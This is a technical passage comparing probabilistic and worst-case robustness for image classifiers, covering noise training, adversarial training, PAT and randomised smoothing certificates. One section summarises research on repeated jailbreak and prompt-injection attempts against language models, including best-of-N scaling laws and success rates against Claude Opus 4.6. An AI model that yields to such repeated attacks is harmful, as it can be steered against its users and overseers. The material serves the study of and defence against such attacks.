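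This appears to contradict the 2022 results. Most of the disagreement arises because Robey and colleagues divide the number of robust images by the number of all test images, whereas *PRBench* divides by the number that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation. Multiplying the benchmark's scores by accuracy on unperturbed images converts them into shares of all images. The "all images" columns in the table show these products for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. The benchmark does not report them.

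| Training method | Accuracy without perturbation | ProbAcc(0.01) at radius 0.03, correct images | Same, all images | Average robustness at radius 0.1, correct images | Same, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 61.7% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 78.6% | 70.7% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 83.8% |
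| PGD | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 96.6% | 81.0% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 96.5% | 84.5% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 97.9% | 72.4% | 95.2% | 70.4% |

KL-PGD and ALP are variants of adversarial training. KL-PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the network's output probabilities most, then trains on it with cross-entropy. ALP (adversarial logit pairing) adds a penalty when the outputs for the original and perturbed images differ.

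At radius 0.03 and a tolerance of 1%, adversarial training scores higher than noise training among correctly classified images, but lower among all images. The reversal is largest for ALP, which scores three points higher than noise training on the benchmark's measure but 17 points lower as a share of all images, because it misclassifies a quarter of them before any noise is added.

Dividing ProbAcc(0.01) by accuracy on unperturbed images reverses the ranking in the 2022 table too, putting PGD ahead of CVaR by about 97.6% to 94.4%. The two studies report nearly the same result for PGD, with 82.3% and 82.2% of all images within the tolerance.

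*PRBench* treats the earlier denominator as an error because it includes images on which the network is "robustly wrong". If the earlier code had counted those images as robust, ProbAcc could have been well above the accuracy on unperturbed images. In the CIFAR-10 results, ProbAcc is below that accuracy for every method, as expected if consistently wrong predictions count as failures. Excluding those images therefore changes what the score measures.

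The score over all images estimates how many future inputs the network will classify correctly and reliably. It is more useful for choosing a network for a camera, since a wrong label does harm with or without noise. The score over correctly classified images measures how stable correct predictions are, which helps researchers separate sensitivity to noise from ordinary error. However, this score can rise when a network misclassifies difficult images before any noise is added. It can also mislead when comparing two networks, because each is scored only on the images it classifies correctly.

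ProbAcc and average robustness also measure different things. ProbAcc(0.01) counts the images on which the network almost never fails under noise, while average robustness is the overall success rate under noise. Multiplying average robustness by accuracy gives the probability that the network labels a random image correctly both before and after a random perturbation.

### Noise stronger than in training

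At radius 0.1, the order by average robustness reverses even when all images count, with uniform-noise training at 77.5%, PGD at 81.0% and KL-PGD at 84.5%. But this radius is more than three times the one used in training. At radius 0.08, noise training and KL-PGD are nearly equal, at 85.6% and 85.7%, and at 0.03 noise training leads by 93.3% to 87.2%. Adversarial training is therefore safer on this network if the noise may be much stronger than expected.

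Training on stronger noise may work as well as KL-PGD. *PRBench* also trained networks on Gaussian and Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is more harmful than uniform noise at the same nominal radius. At radius 0.1, the ordinary network keeps 44.2% of its correct predictions under Gaussian noise and 61.7% under uniform noise. The network trained on Gaussian noise of radius 0.03 reached 86.0% accuracy over all images under uniform noise of radius 0.1, slightly more than KL-PGD.

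The training noise also affects how well robustness carries over to other kinds of noise. The next table gives average robustness under Gaussian noise, converted to all images in the same way.

| Training method | Gaussian noise, radius 0.08 | Gaussian noise, radius 0.1 | Gaussian noise, radius 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.7% | 41.9% | 29.0% |
| Uniform noise | 77.7% | 63.5% | 46.4% |
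| Gaussian noise | 86.1% | 77.8% | 65.8% |
| PGD | 81.0% | 79.2% | 76.7% |

PGD training is much less sensitive to the type and strength of noise. Its score falls by 4.3 points from the first column to the last, while the score for Gaussian-noise training falls by 20.3. Results under Laplace noise are almost the same as under Gaussian noise.

The advantage of adversarial training at radius 0.1 also depends on the network. The benchmark includes five vision transformers pretrained on other data. Even at this radius, uniform-noise training gives four of them their highest average robustness over all images. The largest, with 307 million weights, reaches 92.7% with noise training and 86.3% with the best form of adversarial training. Only the smallest does better with adversarial training, at 84.9% compared with 82.3%. Noise training lowers these networks' accuracy on unperturbed images by less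 than one percentage point, while the various forms of adversarial training lower it by between about 9 and 24 points.

These results weaken the case that methods aimed at random noise are unnecessary. They support using a very simple method, noise training, because it usually does better than the more complicated ones when the test noise is close to the training noise.

### Why CVaR did worse the second time

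CVaR training gave very different results in the two studies, although both used the same type of network, the same data and the same radius. In the first, accuracy was 93.8% on unperturbed images and 0.7% under a ten-step PGD attack. In the second, it was 89.9% on unperturbed images and 41.8% under a similar attack.

A smaller ρ in the second study would explain the direction of these differences. Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ reduces accuracy on unperturbed images and increases accuracy under attack. But the increase in *PRBench* occurred because the first attack failed to find perturbations that exist, not because the network resists search. A different attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.0%.

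Noise training also differs between the studies. In 2022 it left 79.2% of all images within the 1% tolerance, no more than ordinary training did. The benchmark's version reaches 89.4%, close to the 88.6% that Robey and colleagues reported for CVaR, and the two networks also have similar accuracy with and without an attack. If the 2022 experiments used a ρ of 1 or more, CVaR, the winning method, was a form of noise training, which would explain the similarity. The 2022 results would then be better evidence for training on random perturbations than for concentrating on the worst of them.

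### Generalisation and cost

In the same *PRBench* comparison, the gap between robustness on training and test images was 3.9 points for CVaR, 4.8 for noise training, 11.4 for PGD training and 11.7 for AT-PR. AT-PR therefore seems to overfit about as much as PGD training, although it is more accurate on unperturbed images. CVaR has a smaller gap than noise training, but it also has fewer test images within the tolerance.

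The benchmark attributes part of the variation among adversarial methods to penalties like ALP's. According to its stability analysis, a well-chosen penalty keeps the network's outputs for original and perturbed images close, which makes training smoother and tightens the bound on the gap. ALP's gap is small, at 5.3 points. But KL-PGD, which has no penalty, has a gap of 7.3 points, smaller than the gaps of some methods with a penalty, so penalties don't explain all of the variation.

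The differences in cost are larger. The table gives the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images with a ResNet-18.

| Training method | Seconds per pass | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3 | One copy of each image |
| Noise | 3 | One noisy copy of each image |
| KL-PGD | 27 | Ten search steps |
| PGD | 30 | Ten search steps |
| CVaR | 61 | Twenty noisy copies of each image |
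| AT-PR | 160 | Five searches, plus a comparison of their results |

CVaR training takes twice as long as PGD here, although Robey and colleagues describe it as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training. Each noisy copy takes about as much computation as one search step, so 20 copies take more than a ten-step search. Over 100 passes, noise training takes five minutes, PGD 50 minutes and AT-PR almost four and a half hours.

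*PRBench* also combines seven measures into one score, and adversarial training ranks highest when they all have equal weight. Training time then counts as much as accuracy on unperturbed images, and the score includes two measures of the generalisation gap. An engineer who cares mostly about correct labels under mild noise would weight the measures differently.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

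*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (September 2026) proposes another way to combine random sampling and search. Its method, PAT, trains on random samples that are more likely to be harmful than ordinary noise.

PAT combines two distributions. The "distance" distribution, which serves as μ, is Gaussian noise around the original image. The "victim" distribution has a density proportional to exp(c·f), where f is the network's loss and c is a positive constant, so images with a higher loss are more likely. Multiplying the two densities and rescaling gives an "adversarial" distribution, whose samples tend to be close to the original and have a high loss.

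PAT samples from this distribution using Langevin dynamics. It starts from a random image and repeatedly updates it, each time adding a little noise and then taking a step that brings the image closer to the original and raises the loss. The noise keeps the samples from all ending up at the same worst perturbation.

The paper's main theorem is a lower bound on 1 − p, the probability that a draw from the distance distribution leaves the label correct. The bound contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distance and victim distributions, so pushing them apart seems to be the way to make a network robust. But after substituting the definition of the victim distribution, most of the terms cancel and leave

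1 − p ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise)/(lowest loss at which an error can occur).

The average loss is at least p times the lowest loss on any error, because everything other than errors contributes at least zero. Cross-entropy is at least 0.69 whenever the network errs, so this gives the same limit on p as for noise training. Maximising the divergence term in the bound is therefore the same as minimising the average cross-entropy under Gaussian noise, as noise training does.

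PAT approximates this average by oversampling harmful perturbations and weighting each sample in proportion to exp(−c·f) to compensate. A perturbation that appears ten times as often as under ordinary noise gets a tenth of the weight. The paper proves that with enough samples per image, the weighted gradient approaches the average gradient under the distance distribution. An exact version of PAT would therefore converge to noise training, but with more computation per step.

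The practical version instead draws only one sample per image and distributes the weights across a batch of different images. Correct weights would then need an extra factor for each image, and this factor is too hard to compute. Without it, difficult images would get almost no weight, so PAT replaces c in the weights with a much smaller constant β, for example 0.001. An image with a loss of 5 then gets a weight only 0.5% lower than an image with a loss of 0, so the method is very close to unweighted adversarial training on Langevin samples.

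An appendix shows that, when the batch is large, this version minimises the tilted loss over perturbations, with tilt c − β, on a data distribution that gives slightly less weight to fragile images. PAT therefore lies between average-case and worst-case training in a way that earlier work already described, but its sampling method is new.

In the experiments, PAT made networks more robust to strong noise but somewhat less robust to attacks that search for the worst perturbation. The table shows two of the four combinations of network and dataset. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

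| Training method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: noise of scale 0.2 | Same network: PGD attack | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100: noise of scale 0.2 | Same network: PGD attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 77.0% | 45.8% | 59.0% | 24.0% |
| AT-PR | 78.2% | 40.6% | 61.6% | 22.0% |
| PAT without weights | 79.8% | 32.2% | 64.0% | 16.9% |
| PAT | 80.6% | 32.5% | 67.1% | 17.3% |

The noise scores cannot be shares of all images, because at smaller scales they exceed the accuracy on unperturbed images. For example, the wide ResNet scores 92.3% at scale 0.1 but classifies only 50.0% of unperturbed images correctly. If the scores cover only correctly classified images, converting them as before leaves PAT ahead on this network at scale 0.2, with 33.5% of all images to the best rival's 30.9%. At scale 0.1, a rival called clean logit pairing leads PAT by 48.1% to 46.1%.

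The evidence for the weights is weaker than the evidence for the sampling. The weights added 3.1 points on the wide ResNet, but on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 the score was 59.78% with them and 59.83% without. Adding them to PGD raised robustness from 59.0% to 62.2% on the wide ResNet but lowered it from 77.0% to 76.0% on the ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. If β was close to 0.001, such slight weights are unlikely to have caused three-point differences, which could be ordinary variation between training runs.

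The comparison also leaves out noise training, an obvious baseline that minimises the average loss in PAT's lower bound and takes a fraction of the time. The methods it does include are AT-PR and six forms of adversarial training.

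## What if the adversary draws many times or changes its distribution?

The sampling adversary draws once per input, from a μ that it fixed before training. Suppose it instead makes k independent draws for the same input and needs only one error. The probability that no draw causes an error is (1 − p)^k, so the adversary succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each draw independently causes an error with probability p, the chance of at least one error reaches 63% after 100 draws when p = 1%, and after 1,000 draws when p = 0.1%. On average, the first error comes at draw number 1/p. Repeated draws can also come from ordinary noise, with no adversary involved. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second of one scene, with fresh noise each time and p = 0.1%, an error occurs about every 33 seconds on average.

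### Choosing ρ for a budget of draws

To keep the adversary's chance of success over k draws at or below s, the tolerance must be

ρ = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/k),

which is roughly s/k when s is small. For s = 5% and 1,000 draws, ρ is about 0.005%. Certifying that at 95% confidence takes about 58,000 draws without an error. The ratio is the same for any budget: with s = 5%, the tester needs about 58 draws for each one the adversary can make.

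If the boundary is flat, lowering ρ from 1% to 0.005% requires the input to be only slightly farther from it. In 3,072 dimensions, the required distance rises from 0.042ε to 0.070ε.

A learner can also minimise the k-draw success probability directly. Its slope in p is at most k, so it is a Lipschitz function of the robust margin with L = k/2. Empirical risk minimisation therefore works for every finite k, with a bound on the number of examples that grows with k². The ramp loss with ρ = 1/k has the same L and is always between 1 and 1.6 times the k-draw success probability, so training on the ramp loss with ρ = 0.01 is roughly training against 100 draws.

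As k grows, the success probability approaches 1 if p is positive and stays at 0 if p is 0. Unlimited sampling is therefore as effective as search, except that it misses errors to which μ gives probability zero. The number of draws needed depends on the perturbations. If one of 121 equally likely shifts is harmful, 361 draws find it with 95% probability. If the perturbation is uniform over a ball in 3,072 dimensions and a flat decision boundary lies halfway from the center to the edge, the adversary would need on the order of 10¹⁹⁴ draws.

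*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studied a case where sampling gets close to search quickly. Its "worst-of-k" attack draws k random rotations and shifts of an image and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The attack needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. With rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels, trying a grid of 775 combinations cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 3%. Gradient-based search did worse than the grid because it gets stuck at the many local peaks of the loss. A grid is feasible here because only three numbers vary, but it is not feasible for perturbations that change every pixel separately.

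### When some inputs are harder to break

Putting an average failure probability into the formula can badly overestimate how many inputs break. If every input has p = 1%, then 100 draws break 63% of inputs. If 1% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, the average is also 1%, but 100 draws break only 1%. The average failure probability for the ordinary ResNet-18 in *PRBench* is 2.4%, so the formula predicts that 100 draws would break 91% of the correctly classified images. Only 10.2% of those images had a p above 1%, so the true figure can't be much above 67%.

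In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how the average behaves as k grows, using data on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model give a harmful answer that it would normally refuse. For each request, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. The average of this chance over requests shrinks more slowly, as a power law k^(−b), because a few requests have a tiny p and take very many attempts to break. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is 1/(k + 1).

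They proved that, under mild conditions, this power law appears exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B was an exception in their data. Every request broke it within the budget, so it had no group of very hard requests, and the attack's success rose faster than a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across requests, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, and estimate its parameter α from a small number of attempts. If n attempts leave a share u of requests unbroken, N attempts should leave about

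u · (n/N)^α.

With α = 0.4, if 100 attempts break 60% of requests, 1,000 should break about 84%. Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and was off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text of a request did worse than a more elaborate attack, but they overtook it by the fifteenth.

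A Beta distribution gives every request a positive p, so the forecast always rises towards 100% as the number of draws grows. If some requests had p = 0, the rise would stop below 100%, but a small sample isn't enough to distinguish p = 0 from a very small p.

VentureBeat reported similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In a system that operates a graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, 200 of them would almost certainly have succeeded. Either some cases were much harder than others, or repeated attempts tended to fail together. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. (Newer models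 resist such attacks better: Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark.)

### When the distribution changes

The adversary may instead draw once, but from a distribution ν that differs from the μ used in training and testing. If the density of ν is at most c times that of μ everywhere, then the perturbations that cause errors are at most c times as likely under ν as under μ. A failure probability of p under μ therefore becomes at most cp under ν, and to guarantee a tolerance ρ under ν, the tester must certify ρ/c under μ.

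This works well for small sets of perturbations. Suppose one of 121 equally likely shifts is harmful, so p is 0.83%. If ν gives no shift more than 5% probability, c is about 6 and the failure probability is at most 5%.

An adversary that has seen the classifier can reach the bound by moving as much probability as it is allowed onto the harmful perturbations. It then succeeds with probability cp, capped at 1, which is the ramp loss when c = 1/ρ. So the ramp loss at ρ = 0.01 is also the failure probability against an adversary that, after seeing both the classifier and the input, may make any perturbation up to 100 times as likely as under μ. The learning guarantee for the ramp loss covers this adversary, whereas the guarantee that Raman and colleagues proved for an unknown μ requires the adversary to fix its distribution beforehand.

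In high dimension, however, a factor of 100 allows hardly any change. Suppose μ is uniform over a ball of radius 1.1, and ν is uniform over the ball of radius 1 inside it. The density rises by a factor of 1.1^d, which for d = 3,072 is about 10¹²⁷. A classifier that is wrong on the entire smaller ball fails with probability about 10⁻¹²⁷ under μ and 100% under ν. If μ is instead uniform over the smaller ball and ν over the larger, no finite c exists, because part of the larger ball has zero density under μ.

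The bound is this weak because it has to hold wherever the errors are. If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise towards the boundary matters, and the density of that component rises by a factor of at most 1.1. The failure probability falls in this case, for example from 1% to about 0.5%. But the boundary of a trained network may not be flat, so in practice a tester has to sample from each distribution that might occur. Uniform and Gaussian noise of the same nominal radius gave quite different scores in the training comparisons.

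*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* replaces the fixed μ with the most harmful distribution in a chosen set. The resulting score can't be higher than the score under any single distribution in the set, or lower than the worst-case score. If the set includes distributions that put all their probability on one perturbation, the score equals the worst-case score.

The method estimates it by training a small network to produce a mixture of Gaussians that causes as many errors as possible. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, 97% of correctly classified images kept their label under uniform noise and 76% under the learned mixture. Between 0% and 3% kept their label under gradient-based search.

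Robustness could be lower than 76%, because the training didn't find the worst distribution. An adversary that can adapt its distribution to each image should do at least as well as one that uses the same distribution for all images. In the experiments it did worse, with 84% of images keeping their label when the mixture depended on the image and 73% when the mixture was the same for all images. The most effective mixture depended only on the correct label, and 65% of images kept their label against it.

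### The worst of several distributions

The distributional adversarial loss of Ahmadi and colleagues, in which the adversary samples from the worst of several distributions, comes with a learning guarantee. If U(x) is the set of distributions over altered versions of x, the loss is

E[max over u in U(x) of P(h(z) ≠ y)], with z drawn from u.

This is the average failure probability if each set contains a single distribution, and the worst-case loss if each distribution always produces the same altered input. All other cases lie between these two.

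If no set has more than K distributions, minimising this loss on the training data takes a number of examples of order

(VC · ln(mK/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where m is the number of draws from each distribution for each example, of order (1/ε²) · ln(1/ε). The argument is the same as for a finite perturbation set, applied to the nmK altered inputs that n training examples produce.

The number of examples the learner needs grows slowly with K, the number of distributions, but the number of altered inputs grows quickly because the learner has to sample from every distribution. With a VC dimension of 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, going from 10 distributions to 10,000 raises the main term for examples from about 10,000 to 17,000 and the number of altered inputs from 23 million to 39 billion.

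Ahmadi and colleagues extend the result to infinite sets of distributions that K representatives cover. In one version, every distribution is within ε′ of a representative in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The guarantee then gets worse by ε′. In the other version, no distribution's density exceeds the highest of the representatives' densities at any point. A classifier with zero training loss then has a true loss below Kε instead of ε. This is another density-ratio bound, since the highest of K densities is at most K times their average.

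The randomness can also come from the defence, as when the adversary searches for one altered image and the classifier then adds noise or makes some other random choice. Each altered image then corresponds to one distribution in U(x). Ahmadi and colleagues remove this randomness by fixing t random choices in advance and taking a majority vote over them. If a random choice is wrong with probability at most 0.4 on every altered image, a large enough vote is very likely to be right on all of them. The required t grows with the logarithm of the number of altered images. For CIFAR-10 images in which each colour value can change by up to eight brightness levels, their formula gives about 87 million votes.

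In their experiment, they trained 11 ResNet-18 networks, each with different random filters that stayed fixed, and compared the networks' vote with an existing method that draws fresh filters 30 times for each image. Under a PGD attack, the vote was 63.0% accurate and the existing method 62.5%. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because the vote combined 11 separately trained networks. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (67.0% for the vote) than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the harsher test. This suggests that the attacks were not well adapted to the defence.

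The guarantee also assumes that the learner can list the distributions, sample from each and find the exact minimum of the training loss. The loss counts only one draw per input.

The next table compares these adversaries on one input with 1,000 possible shifts. Exactly one shift is harmful, and all are equally likely under μ.

| Adversary | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| One draw from μ | 0.1% |
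| Worst of two distributions, uniform over 500 shifts each | 0.2% |
| 100 draws from μ | 9.5% |
| One draw, with any shift up to 100 times as likely as under μ | 10% |
| Search | 100% |

### When does the sampling model fit?

The sampling model suits noise that nobody chooses in order to cause errors, such as sensor noise or ordinary variation in how people use a device. Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety. Safety engineers already work with acceptable failure rates, such as failures per hour or per demand, because some risk always remains. They can derive a tolerance for the classifier from the rate they accept for the whole system. A wrong label may not cause an accident if the system has backups, and a requirement that no harmful perturbation exist would rule out classifiers that are safe enough.

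The acceptable error rate per draw can be extremely low for a system that makes many draws. At 30 independent pictures a second, keeping the chance of any error in an hour below 5% requires an error rate of at most about one in two million. A system that acts only when two successive pictures agree can accept a higher rate if their errors are independent. With an error rate of p = 0.1%, two independent errors in a row have a probability of one in a million. If the errors come from dirt on the lens, however, the dirt affects both pictures in the same way, and the probability of two errors in a row is still close to 0.1%.

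Engineers also rarely know μ. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* notes that they are supposed to justify it for each application and often can't. The distribution may vary with the input, since darker parts of a picture can be noisier and motion blur depends on an object's speed. Engineers can record a camera's real noise and test on that, but they have no comparable record of what a future attacker will do.

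Some attackers do behave like samplers. Someone who can neither query the classifier nor see its weights may have nothing better than random changes. Others with no more access can still search, by computing gradients on a substitute model and hoping that the result transfers. An attacker who can see which attempts succeeded, as a spammer often can, also has feedback that the sampling threat model leaves out.

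Feedback helps an attacker a lot, even without gradients. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers for whom a defence, once broken, stays broken. Suppose p is 0.1% and an attacker makes 10,000 attempts on one input. A sampler succeeds about 10 times, while an attacker who repeats the first perturbation that works needs about 1,000 attempts to find it and then succeeds about 9,000 times.

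The same paper points out that each attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. If the defender detects 1% of attempts and then blocks the attacker, an attack with p = 0.1% succeeds undetected only about 9% of the time, however many attempts the attacker plans. Detection can therefore make a small p useful against someone who keeps guessing. It helps less against many attackers, since at least one of ten independent attackers would succeed 61% of the time. It also does little against someone who searches on a substitute model and submits only the result.

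An adversary that searches also finds the rare failures that a tolerance permits. Willison (2026), in *26th June 2026*, discusses a prompt-injection challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If these had been independent draws from one distribution, they would show with 95% confidence that p was at most 0.05%. Willison argues that the failed attempts are no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker, and advises against deploying a system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

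Protection against search also increases errors under random noise, whether or not an attacker appears. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wang and colleagues, replacing noise training with adversarial training raised the error rate under random noise from 7.6% to 11.9% and lowered it under search from 99.8% to 59.9%. If some inputs come from attackers who search and the rest carry only random noise, adversarial training makes fewer errors once the attackers' share is above about 10%. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, adversarial training reduces total harm once that share is above about 1%.

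## Can protection against sampling give protection against search?

Protection against sampling does not generally give protection against search. A classifier can be right on 99.99% of the perturbations of an input and still have a small region of errors close to that input, which a searching adversary will find. In high dimension, the region can even be wide, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a classifier could be wrong at every point within 0.997ε of an input, including the input itself, and still be right on 99.99% of uniform draws from the ball of radius ε.

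Drawing more samples helps only if they cover the ball. If a tester knew that the label never changes within ε/2 of any tested point, they could rule out every error by checking points whose balls of radius ε/2 together cover the ball of radius ε. But halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2^d, so this takes at least 2^d points, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions and about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image. Testers rarely know this about a network, and if the guarantee held only within a smaller radius, they would need even more points.

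### Letting noisy copies vote

Randomised smoothing gets around this problem by replacing the classifier. It takes a trained classifier f, makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of scale σ to each, and outputs the label that f gives most often. Suppose f labels a share q of the noisy copies correctly, so that its sampled failure probability is 1 − q. If q is above one half, no perturbation of Euclidean length less than

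σΦ⁻¹(q)

can change the result of the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this guarantee, which improved on weaker ones from earlier work.

With two classes, the proof looks for the f that would suffer most from a given perturbation:

1. The adversary moves the input x by a distance r, which moves the centre of the noise by the same amount.
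2. We know only that f errs on a share 1 − q of the noise around x. The adversary gains most if these errors lie where the move raises the noise's density by the largest factor.
3. That factor grows steadily in the direction of the move and is constant in all perpendicular directions. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move and errs everywhere beyond it. For its errors to have probability 1 − q, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(q) from x.
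4. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(q) − r away, so f is right on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ) of the noisy copies. This is above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(q).

For σ = 0.25 and q = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. After a perturbation of length 0.3, at least 87% of the noisy copies still get the right label. Unlike the guarantee for the noise-and-vote learner of Ashtiani and colleagues, the formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, because smoothing votes over the same noise used to measure q.

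With more than two classes the radius can be larger, because the adversary has to make a single wrong class get more votes than the right one. If the right class gets 60% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, the radius is 0.77σ, compared with 0.25σ for two classes.

The guarantee covers only the vote, not f. If f is right on 99.99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25, the vote cannot change within a distance of 0.93, even if f itself errs at a distance of 0.001. An engineer who certifies the vote but deploys f gets no protection from the certificate. The isoperimetric inequality implies that if f errs on 1% of noisy copies, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.58 of a point where f errs, and 0.58 is also the distance within which the vote is safe at that error rate.

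The certificate also says only that the label stays the same. If the vote mislabels x, the certificate covers the wrong label.

This radius is the largest that can be proved from q alone, because the flat-boundary classifier in the proof is safe only up to that distance. A real network may be safe much further out, but showing this takes more information about f.

### From 2019 to 2026

Nobody can compute q exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. For each image, they used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on q with 99.9% confidence. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

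The table compares their ImageNet results with those from six years later in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). A perturbation of length 1.0 can change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
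| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures are among the highest of recent years, but they come from only 100 images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The 2019 figures come from 500 images and a much smaller network.

Much of the progress comes from removing the noise before classifying. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy in one step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The theorem still applies because it allows any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. But the denoiser makes mistakes, and its output can differ from the images the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search during training for noise that makes the denoised images as misleading as possible and train the classifier on those images, which improves the guarantee even though it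 rests on random noise.

On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 46.6%, compared with 22% for the original method. At radius 0.25, a 2019 method without a denoiser does better, with 74.9% to their 69.6%. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports beating all its baselines, with 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues had already reported 54.6% and 56% in those two settings, though with different networks and test images.

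### The price of a certificate

At 110 seconds per image, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) gives this computing time as its reason for seeking a faster method. Large radii require many more noisy copies of each image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on q gives a radius of only 3.8σ. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies with the same label, and 5σ takes 24 million.

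Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An adversary can force an abstention, without producing a wrong label, by moving an image to a place where the vote is nearly tied.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. The method approximates the network by a linear function near the input, works out how noise would spread through it, and samples from the resulting distribution of outputs. This is up to 494 times faster on small devices. But the confidence bound then applies to the approximation's vote, and holds for the real network only if the approximation is good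 enough.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because f has to recognise very noisy images. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that the noise has length about σ√d, while the certified radius is at most about 4σ. For a 224 by 224 colour image and σ = 0.25, the noise has length about 97 and the certified radius is at most about 1. Networks trained only on clean images handle this noise badly, and Lin and colleagues show that their certified accuracy drops sharply. Training f on noisy images is therefore very useful for the vote, even though it does almost nothing to protect f itself against a searching adversary.

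The choice of σ is a compromise. The next table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), for one pretrained denoiser and classifier and 10,000 noisy copies per image.

| Noise scale σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
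| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. With 10,000 copies, no image can get a radius above 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25.

Sun and colleagues choose σ separately for each image. Because an adversary might try to change the choice of σ instead of the label, they also smooth the network that picks σ and certify both votes. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Their method certifies 6.7% of images at radius 2.0 and correctly classifies 70.5% of unperturbed images. No single σ in the table comes close to matching both figures. At radius 0.5, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies about four percentage points more images. Certifying an image with their method takes 23 seconds instead of 14.

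### When the adversary may change every pixel a little

An adversary that can change each of d pixel values by up to c can make a perturbation of Euclidean length c√d, so a Euclidean radius R covers changes of only up to R/√d per value. A radius of 0.58 covers 2.7 brightness levels per value on CIFAR-10 but only 0.4 of a level on a 224 by 224 image, too little to cover a one-level change to every value.

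A common benchmark allows each pixel value to change by up to eight levels. Covering these changes on CIFAR-10 requires a certified radius of 1.74, and the method of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.8% of images at 1.75. A 224 by 224 image requires a radius of 12.2. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

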